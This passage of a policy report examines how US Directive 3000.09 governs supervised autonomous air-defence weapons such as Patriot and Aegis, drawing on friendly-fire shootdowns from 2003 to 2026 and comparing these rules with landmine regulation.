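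Human Rights Watch wrote that, from its point of view, the most significant unintended engagements were those that harmed civilians or their property. A humanitarian campaign to protect civilians therefore had less reason to study the deaths of the three airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003.

Human Rights Watch also left existing missile defences such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome out of its proposed ban. It considered them automatic rather than autonomous, because they carry out a programmed sequence in a "structured environment". That description fits a ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea reasonably well, but it fits Patriot much less well, because the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

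Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor's role was too limited to make a real difference. Hawley described supervision by badly trained Patriot crews in much the same way. The definition could have led Human Rights Watch to propose stricter rules for supervised defences, but it accepted lighter ones, as the Pentagon did. In November 2012 both concentrated their proposed restrictions on weapons that did not yet exist, although the fatal Patriot accidents had involved a kind of weapon already in service.

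## What does Directive 3000.09 require of supervised systems?

The Directive's general rules cover the design, testing and use of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Most supervised defences must follow the general rules but are exempt from this senior review. The second version of the Directive took effect in January 2023, and in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise it.

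### Rules for every weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 version of the Directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that defends this flexibility on the grounds that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

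The Directive's flexible standard makes sense for supervised defences, since a ship facing a dozen missiles needs different arrangements from a battery in crowded airspace. But that flexibility also makes violations hard to prove. If the Directive had existed in 2002, the Army could have argued that automatic fire by default was appropriate for Patriot.

The rules on testing are more concrete. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Testers must look for unplanned behaviour and check that later software changes have not weakened the weapon's safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for new tests. This duty is relevant to Patriot, which the Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks and then used among thousands of friendly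 flights.

The Pentagon's operational test office provides some outside scrutiny by evaluating the weapons under its oversight. But the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography. The rule is useful against a weapon that might wander off and find the wrong target, but much less so in air defence, where a missile can hit a friendly jet within seconds and inside the area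 the battery is defending.

The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, provide feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The 2023 text adds that the controls could, for example, show which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have helped the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown, who apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would make them fire. It would have been less help to the crew that shot down the Tornado, who needed to know how weak the evidence was for classifying the aircraft as a missile. Another new clause calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which comes closer to meeting that need.

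Finally, each service must certify that its operators are trained to exercise judgement and use the weapon lawfully. It must also review its training and doctrine periodically, so that crews and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy. These duties closely match Hawley's complaints about Patriot. The Department of Defense's 2012 text already included them, yet Hawley still found Patriot's courses too short in 2017. Each service certifies its own crews, so a service that is satisfied with weak training can approve it.

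### Must a human be in the loop?

CSIS points out that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people, including senior officers, have believed that it does. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said that a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against a human, and he thought this was well within current policy. A colonel who made the same mistake that year worked on counter-drone weapons, many of which could qualify for the exemption from senior review.

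Horowitz explains that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The Directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, but that decision can come well before the system picks a target. Before a Phalanx gun fires automatically, a commander authorises its use to protect the ship and an operator switches it to automatic mode. Horowitz counts both as human judgement, although nobody chooses the particular missile the gun shoots at. The Congressional Research Service likewise explains that judgement requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

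For a supervised weapon, then, choosing the mode can itself be the human judgement that the Directive requires. This reading is faithful to the text, but under it the requirement might have done little in 2003, because somebody had chosen to put the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles before one of them shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18. The Directive leaves open whether that choice was an appropriate level of judgement. Horowitz also stresses that an accountable human always authorises the use of force. Accountability may make commanders more careful when they choose a mode, but it cannot stop a missile already in flight.

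### The local-defence exemption

A supervised autonomous weapon can skip senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its operators can step in and end an engagement.
- It selects and engages materiel, the military's word for equipment, rather than people.
- Its purpose is local defence against an attempted attack that is "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board.

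The glossary does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". In ordinary military use, a time-critical attack is one that leaves very little time to respond, so a single fast missile could qualify.

The condition about materiel does not protect people inside a targeted aircraft, because an aircraft is materiel even with a crew aboard. It would not have protected the airmen whom Patriot killed in 2003, or the passengers of an airliner. It does rule out, for example, a sentry gun that picks out individual intruders. The 2012 version barred these weapons from "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre, who led its drafting, considers the substance unchanged.

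The 2023 version also extended the exemption to "networked defense", where the weapon need not be on the base or ship it protects. Scharre reads the old text as requiring the weapon to be close to people who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. He had earlier cited this closeness as one reason supervised defences were less dangerous than other autonomous weapons. The wider exemption covers weapons without that safeguard.

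Breaking Defense reports that a weapon with nobody nearby may still fire if the network fails, but this is doubtful. The Directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene even after a system failure, and its glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that kept firing after losing contact with its only supervisor would arguably not qualify for the exemption. However, the Directive does not directly specify what such a weapon must do when the link drops. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications, but the 2023 version omits this rule.

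Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that supervised defences have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. He cites Phalanx, which recently protected Navy ships in the Red Sea from Houthi missiles. His argument is weaker for Patriot because, by Hawley's account, the Army did not act on the warning signs in its ordinary tests. Senior review could delay urgently needed defences, but the Deputy Secretary can waive it in an emergency. It would not slow down a crew under attack, because it takes place before development and before fielding.

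The exemption also makes the ordinary reviews more important, and the Pentagon has been trying to speed these up for counter-drone weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covered safety reviews as well as radio frequencies and software approvals. In November, he issued a corrected version instructing officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the department's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

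The task force's spokesman said it aimed to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. Some of the delays may well be pointless. But a safety reviewer with doubts about a weapon now has more reason to approve it quickly, and an exempt weapon gets no later senior review that could catch a mistake.

### Three cases

The 2023 version includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon avoids the review if the answer to any of its questions is yes:

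| Question | Existing Patriot battery | New gun on a crewed ship | Supervised drone sent to find and attack tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it for semi-autonomous use only? | No | No | No |
| Does it defend people against a time-critical or saturation attack? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it defend an unmanned vehicle or vessel? | No need to ask | No need to ask | No |
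| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment? | No need to ask | No need to ask | No |
| Senior review? | No | No | Yes, twice |

The second and third questions apply only to supervised weapons that target equipment. The chart also leaves out the word "local", so it describes the exemption more loosely than the policy paragraph does. The paragraph is the safer guide because the chart only illustrates the policy.

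Directive 3000.09 requires senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984, so existing batteries are past both stages, but the question of review can still arise when the Army modifies the system. Patriot cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons because it has an automatic mode. Scharre's commentary, which mentions Patriot and Aegis, says that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed", but this is true only if no other exemption applies. The local-defence exemption normally applies, and Breaking Defense confirms that it covers such systems in both versions of the Directive.

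The exemption covers "static defense of installations with personnel", but some batteries in 2003 were protecting ground troops during an invasion. On a strict reading, an army in the field might not count as an installation. Regional commanders must also make sure that nobody uses a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, which could restrict automatic fire against aircraft that pose no urgent threat.

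However, the exemption depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, and a mistake does not change that intention. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode to stop ballistic missiles, which is the kind of use the exemption permits.

Suppose the Navy develops a successor to Phalanx that fires automatically at missiles and drones while a sailor watches. The gun defends a crewed ship, so it needs no senior review, though the department is supposed to record this conclusion before formal development and again before fielding. The Navy must still test the gun, complete a legal review, build readable controls and certify its crews.

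Small changes to the gun could affect whether it needs senior review. It would need review if the Navy added a mode for firing at individual swimmers, because it would then be selecting people as targets, or if its operators had no way to override it. Mounting it on an uncrewed ship would have required review in 2012 but does not under the 2023 rules.

Suppose a drone searches a valley for a certain model of enemy tank and attacks any it finds, while an operator watches and can call it off. The drone counts as autonomous because a model of tank is not a specific target group. Its purpose is attack, so neither exemption for defensive weapons applies, and it needs review even though the operator can stop it.

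The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. Research, prototypes and early experiments need no approval.

Much of what these officials check, including testing, training and legality, is already covered by the general rules. But before development they must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre thinks this addition is important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they might attack the wrong thing. The general rules aim to reduce unintended engagements but contain no separate check for such risks. Top officials must therefore consider the risk to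 bystanders from the tank-hunting drone, but they need not consider the risk to friendly pilots from a new, exempt air-defence system.

The maker of the drone could avoid senior review by requiring an operator to approve each target. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the department does not intend it to choose its own targets in any mode, even if its software could. Tan describes a close real-world example, Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, an operator makes the final decision to attack.

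It is unclear how often senior review has taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. The exemptions already covered the supervised defences in service, and CSIS found that some officers thought the policy ruled out weapons that it allowed. Either could explain why nobody applied, though CSIS took the absence of applicants as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the review was.

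### What changed between 2012 and 2023

On the day of the new version's release, Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. For supervised systems, the main differences are these:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt defence of people | Crewed bases and platforms | The same, plus defence by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
| Exempt defence of unmanned vehicles | None | Supervised weapons that target equipment |
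| Name for the class | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised", with "operator" defined as a person |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Advice on whether a weapon needs review | No dedicated body | A permanent working group |
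| Request for a waiver | The three reviewing officials | Any one of the officials involved in the reviews |

The change from "human" to "operator" makes no practical difference, because the operator must still be a person. The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters much more. Scharre notes that the department can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, and that the exemption omits the wording about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. The conditions are therefore looser for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles than for those that protect a crew.

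This is hard to justify by the usual argument for automatic modes. If a weapon doesn't fire and a missile gets through, sailors may die on a crewed ship, but on an empty vessel the Navy loses only equipment, unless that vessel was protecting people nearby. A mistaken shot from either ship could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for weapons defending drones depends heavily on the word "defending", because almost any weapon on a drone deep in enemy territory could count as defending it. For example, he said, a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon could wander near enemy tanks and open fire. The exemption still requires a supervisor and covers only vehicles on operational deployment, but the text doesn't limit how far a weapon may go to defend one.

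The working group includes officials from policy, testing, legal, AI and other offices. It advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and supports the reviewers, but does not make the decisions. According to Scharre, the old version of the directive did not make clear whom to ask or how to begin. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thinks the clearer procedure gives project managers a "green light" and makes autonomous weapons easier to approve. The group may also reduce the chance that a weapon goes without a review it should have had.

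Only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, and only in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review included in the senior review. The new version does not have this restriction. The change may not matter much, because the general rules separately require a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies one of these weapons.

### Human Rights Watch's criticisms

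Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It welcomed the new geographic limits, but thought the department kept the old loopholes and weakened some of the wording. An unnamed Pentagon official answered several of its points at a briefing for campaigners five days after the release.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is disputed. The 2012 version defined it as a use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version changed this to a use of force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would exclude unintended harm from an attack on the intended target, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. An official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition to include "anything that is targeted, that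 wasn't designed to be targeted".

Human Rights Watch has the better reading, though its example overstates the effect of the change. The 2012 and 2023 versions both include excessive collateral damage. If debris from a successful intercept hit a house, the 2023 wording would cover the damage only if it was excessive, whereas the 2012 wording could cover it either way.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the department had deleted several references to "control". It prefers that word to "judgment" because control includes the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental decision. The official said the deletions were for "technical accuracy", because people had asked what control meant and how it differed from judgment. Horowitz adds that the United States has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons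 receive. For supervised systems, at least, the definition still covers the physical act by requiring that operators be able to end an engagement.

In response to the complaint that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, the official said that the department's style guide forbids "shall" and that nobody had meant to weaken the duties. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more significant, and Scharre agrees that it is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a system like Patriot will never fire on a friendly aircraft. But the Directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

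Human Rights Watch accepted that an exception for local-defence weapons "may be legitimate". It described these weapons as semi-autonomous, although the Directive classes them as autonomous. It was more concerned that the department could still approve weapons that target people, or waive the review.

### What the Directive leaves out

The Directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the "establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects these thresholds to help settle how safe a weapon must be, but the Directive sets no deadline for them and does not require anyone to publish them. A reader could not tell from the text alone whether Patriot's record in 2003, two friendly aircraft shot down in about 41,000 flights, was acceptable.

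The directive also sets no minimum time for the supervisor to object. An operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a weapon might meet that standard by allowing the operator to stop the second wrong shot rather than the first. The directive does not limit how many weapons or tracks one person may supervise. A service may make automatic mode the default, as the Army did in 2002, if it considers this an appropriate level of judgement.

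The Directive also has no specific rule for two of the three shortfalls that the Defense Science Board identified after the Patriot shootdowns. It does not mention IFF and does not require air-defence systems to share their data on an aircraft. Officials could cover both under realistic testing, but a weapon might pass its own tests and still lack crucial information that another unit has.

The Directive also does not require anyone to report unintended engagements to the public, or even to the officials who conduct senior reviews. It requires the department to collect data on fielded weapons as part of testing and monitoring. Congress requires notices of waivers and changes to the Directive and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these rules requires the department to report accidents,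 though a Senate committee's draft law would create a repository for failures and near misses. The yearly report may not cover Patriot, because the Congressional Research Service treats supervised weapons as a separate category from lethal autonomous ones.

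## Have later incidents shown that the problem was fixed?

Some of the failures behind the 2003 shootdowns have happened again. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter while the ship's IFF system was faulty, and people with enough information to prevent the mistake did not do so. It is harder to tell whether automatic modes have become safer, because people appear to have ordered the shots in the main losses since 2003.

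### What changed after 2003

The Army's changes to Patriot, mainly extra oversight and revised training, concerned the people working with the software. In 2017, Hawley thought the Army had only partly corrected its reliance on rote drills, and mistakes like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests.

Hawley puts some of the blame on how the Pentagon develops weapons, a process he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Officials write detailed requirements, contractors build the system, and testing and fielding follow in a fixed order. Most of the serious evaluation comes near the end, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. But engineers often have to find out by trial and error how well a crew and its software work together, and for that they need a prototype and expert operators. Hawley saw the same waterfall process in the programmes for Patriot's successors.

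Ding (2024) gives this stage even more weight, tracing Patriot's malfunction in 2003 to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Ding argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. If that is right, retraining the crews did not fix what caused the system to mislabel aircraft. Retraining could still have prevented some mistaken shots, because a more patient crew would probably not have fired on the Tornado.

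The services also replaced Mode 4 IFF with Mode 5, but the Gettysburg's crew was still having trouble with Mode 5 more than four years after the conversion deadline.

### The USS Gettysburg

The Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, hours after the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s coming in to land. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation.

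The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Published accounts of the investigation do not state which mode Aegis was in. But investigators called the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). This suggests that a person ordered the ship to fire, as every Aegis mode except Auto-Special requires.

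Several sources of identification had failed or were unreliable that night:

- The IFF system had intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed out-of-date information, did not show Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data.
- Link 16, the data link that connects ships and aircraft, had worked badly for weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shootdown.
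- The ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land.
- An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its own radar.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives most of these details.

A new watch took over while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was faulty. The crew might have allowed for the fault if everyone had known about it. The new operators saw the F/A-18s as unknown contacts, and people on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Because the IFF was faulty, the lack of a friendly reply was only weak evidence that the jets were hostile.

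The cruiser had also sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning the attack on Yemen, and the air-defence plan for that night did not reach every unit involved. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the captain, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

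Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain, an officer on the strike group's staff, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

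Scharre's case for human approval depends on a person noticing the first mistake and not approving any more shots. On the Gettysburg, about a minute separated the two shots, which left little time for news of the first to reach the captain. Even when a person orders each shot, a crew can therefore repeat an error if the shots come faster than reports of what they hit.

The case also weakens the contrast Kahn and colleagues drew between an Army that trusted its machines and a Navy that distrusted them. The Navy's 1991 manual had warned crews that IFF might be faulty, but investigators found that an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working contributed to the shootdown. Kahn and colleagues did caution that mishaps were still possible under stress.

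The Navy has since changed the software and begun 15 training initiatives. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis since the incident. The software work supports Ding's emphasis on development, since better training on one ship could not have removed a fault that many ships shared. But the fault does not explain why people who had the right information failed to use it.

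The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so that they could change their practices. The Navy redacted many of the other conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the fixes match the causes. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group as causes. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would not learn of the equipment failures.

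### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

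That phrase could mean a ground battery, and Kuwait operates Patriot batteries. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, though it noted a Wall Street Journal report that blamed a fighter jet.

The evidence now favours the explanation that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the three US F-15Es. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* reports that three sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.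 Civilians on the ground also filmed an air-to-air engagement, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026).

The damage fits this account but is weaker evidence. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* says that missing tails and a fire near the rear of one jet suggest a missile hit from behind, but a ground-launched missile can also hit an aircraft from behind. At that point, neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed what had fired. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) still relied on Central Command's original description on 7 December 2026.

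If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the loss is not direct evidence about supervised air defences such as Patriot. If a Patriot battery fired after all, investigators would still need to find out whether it was in automatic mode.

It is also unclear which identification step failed. New Lines Magazine asked whether all three F-15Es had failed to answer IFF queries or whether the fault was on the receiving side. If each transponder had a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared cause is more plausible, such as wrong codes in all three jets, a fault in the shooter's equipment, or a pilot who did not check.

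Central Command opened an investigation in March. In late September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Until investigators explain it publicly, people outside the investigation cannot compare their recommendations with the lessons of 2003.

The United States lost another jet on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", but that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. The aircraft that targeted it would not normally count as a supervised autonomous weapon.

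### Sorting the cases by cause

Each of these incidents is evidence about automatic modes only if an automatic mode selected the target and fired. In other cases, a person acted on a machine's wrong classification, or people made the mistake largely on their own.

| Target | What fired | Main source of the error | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Aegis cruiser, on the captain's order | People, with a confusing change of track number | Fairly certain |
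| American A-6, 1996 | Japanese Phalanx, on an officer's order | The gun locked on to the wrong object and the officer fired too early | Fairly certain |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot, apparently with the crew's approval | A person acted on the machine's classification | Probable |
| Patriot radar, 2003 | American F-16, on the pilot's decision | People, as far as is known | Uncertain |
| American F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot | Automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | Probable |
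| American F/A-18, 2024 | Aegis cruiser, on the captain's order | People, with faulty identification equipment | Probable |
| Three American F-15Es, 2026 | Probably a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Unknown | Uncertain |
| American F-16, 2026 | Another American aircraft | Unknown | Preliminary |

The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is the only one in which the system probably fired automatically, though according to one account an operator approved the shot. The Phalanx on the USS Jarrett was also in automatic mode when it malfunctioned in 1991, but it did not bring down an aircraft.

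The Gettysburg case is the hardest to classify. The ship's equipment failed to show that the jets were friendly, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether software or sailors first labelled them as missiles. If the software did, the case would be more like the Tornado's. The investigators put most weight on the captain's judgement and the failure of others to correct it, so for now the incident seems better classified as a human failure.

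The Defense Science Board had identified poor IFF and poor data sharing as two of the shortfalls behind the Patriot incidents. Both contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown more than 21 years later, in a different service and with a newer version of IFF. The identification problem was therefore not fixed across US air defences by 2024, regardless of any changes to Patriot's software. An automatic mode would have had to use the same faulty information, but, as with the Vincennes, nobody can say whether it would have done better or worse.

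### Why public data cannot give an error rate

A list of accidents cannot show which mode is more dangerous without knowing how much crews used each one. A basic comparison would need this figure for each mode:

*error rate = wrong engagements ÷ hours of operation in that mode*

In a hypothetical example, a type of weapon operates for 10,000 hours and causes four wrong engagements, one in automatic mode and three in semi-automatic mode.

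| Hours in automatic mode | Hours in semi-automatic mode | Automatic error rate | Semi-automatic error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 3,300 hours |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 per 5,000 hours | 1 per 1,667 hours |

For the same accidents, automatic mode is 33 times as dangerous with the first set of hours but only a third as dangerous with the second. The hours that US crews spend in automatic mode are not public. A good comparison would also need the number of friendly aircraft that came within range, because an hour over an empty sea is very different from an hour beside a busy air base.

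The count of mistakes is also incomplete, because a shot that misses may remain secret. Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship destroyed. The Navy officially disclosed the second missile, which missed, and the third targeted jet a year later, although an account from aircrew had already appeared on social media.

Official tallies of aircraft losses have similar gaps. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted 42 US aircraft lost or damaged in the first 40 days of the war with Iran, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). The agency relied on news reports and official statements, had no access to classified damage assessments, and warned that classification and continued fighting could change the count. Its updated report, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*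 (2026), lists the three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire, a category that does not distinguish a pilot's mistake from an automatic launch.

Abraham reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so an analyst who searched only for the old term might miss later incidents.

With so few cases, a single event can also distort the figures. Valduga points out that friendly fire destroyed three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign, or 75%. All three losses came from one incident and probably shared a cause. Counting them as one mistake avoids exaggerating how often such mistakes happen, but it understates the harm.

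Finally, there have been few wars in which US air defences faced enemy missiles while many friendly aircraft were overhead. These wars also differed in their weapons, enemies and rules of engagement, so combining them would give a larger sample but would not describe any particular system well.

### What a long run without incidents proves

A quiet record is good evidence of safety only if there were many chances for something to go wrong. If the chance of a wrong shot is the same in every encounter, then:

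*probability of no wrong shots ≈ e^(−number of encounters × chance of a wrong shot per encounter)*

The 2003 campaign gave a rough rate of one shootdown per 1.2 million possible observations of friendly flights by Patriot batteries. Suppose that the Army had fixed nothing and the rate stayed the same. The likelihood of a clean record would then depend on how many encounters followed:

| Later encounters | Expected shootdowns | Probability of a clean record |
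|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.2 million | 1 | 37% |
| 3.6 million | 3 | 5% |

A clean record over 120,000 encounters would therefore be almost no evidence that the fixes had worked, however many years it covered. A clean record over 3.6 million encounters would be strong evidence that the rate had fallen. The true rate in 2003 was probably higher, in which case fewer encounters would be enough to show an improvement.

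Even strong evidence that unintended engagements had become less frequent would not show which change had reduced them. If the reduction came from the Air Force's control over Patriot's shots, the danger could return once commanders lifted that restriction because of the good record.

A long period without a shootdown may prove little. Before the Gettysburg incident, the Navy's last such shootdown was in 1988, according to a former naval officer cited by the American Homefront Project (2025). For most of those 36 years, Navy ships were not defending themselves against frequent missile attacks with their own aircraft nearby. The Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18 within a week of arriving in the Red Sea.

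The Red Sea campaign was a better test. Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, and the Gettysburg was apparently the first US ship in that time to shoot down a friendly aircraft. This suggests that such mistakes were uncommon even in heavy fighting, but it does not show how many near misses there were or how often crews used automatic modes.

A period without incidents can also make the next mistake more likely. Hawley warns that when a system works well for a long time, its operators may skip checks they would otherwise make. He thinks this happened with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War.

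## Why were supervised systems not regulated in the way that other weapons were?

Fairly exact rules govern what landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers must or must not do. The United States has accepted treaty limits on mines and lasers, and for some years it set its own strict limit on cluster munitions. No comparably exact rule covers supervised autonomous weapons. The Directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment and "sufficient confidence" from testing, and its local-defence exemption means that most of these weapons do not need senior review.

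### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine can kill a farmer or a child decades after a war has ended. The members of the CCW responded with technical standards in the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996). When aircraft or artillery scatter these mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers keep them in a marked, fenced and monitored area.

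If an aircraft scatters 10,000 mines, the rules allow up to 1,000 to fail to self-destruct on time, but only 10 to still work after 120 days. A manufacturer whose self-destruct mechanism barely meets the first limit therefore needs a backup that disables 99% of the mines that don't self-destruct.

The protocol came into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The United States joined it in 1999 but never joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which bans all anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off. Successive US governments said they still needed such mines in Korea, as Abramson explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

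Beyond the protocol, US policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with each president. In June 2014 the Obama administration stopped producing and buying them, as Just Security reported, and it later limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration removed the geographic limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in June 2022, according to Roque's *US rolls back more permissive 2020 anti-personnel landmine policy*. But in late 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

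On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the limit again. His memo (Department of War, 2025) lets regional commanders decide when to use mines and ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days. An interim policy applies until Hegseth signs the new one. The 90-day deadline passed in early March 2026. A month later, the letter in Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) asked the department what its current policy was and cited evidence that US forces had dropped anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no sign of anti-personnel mines among those dropped.

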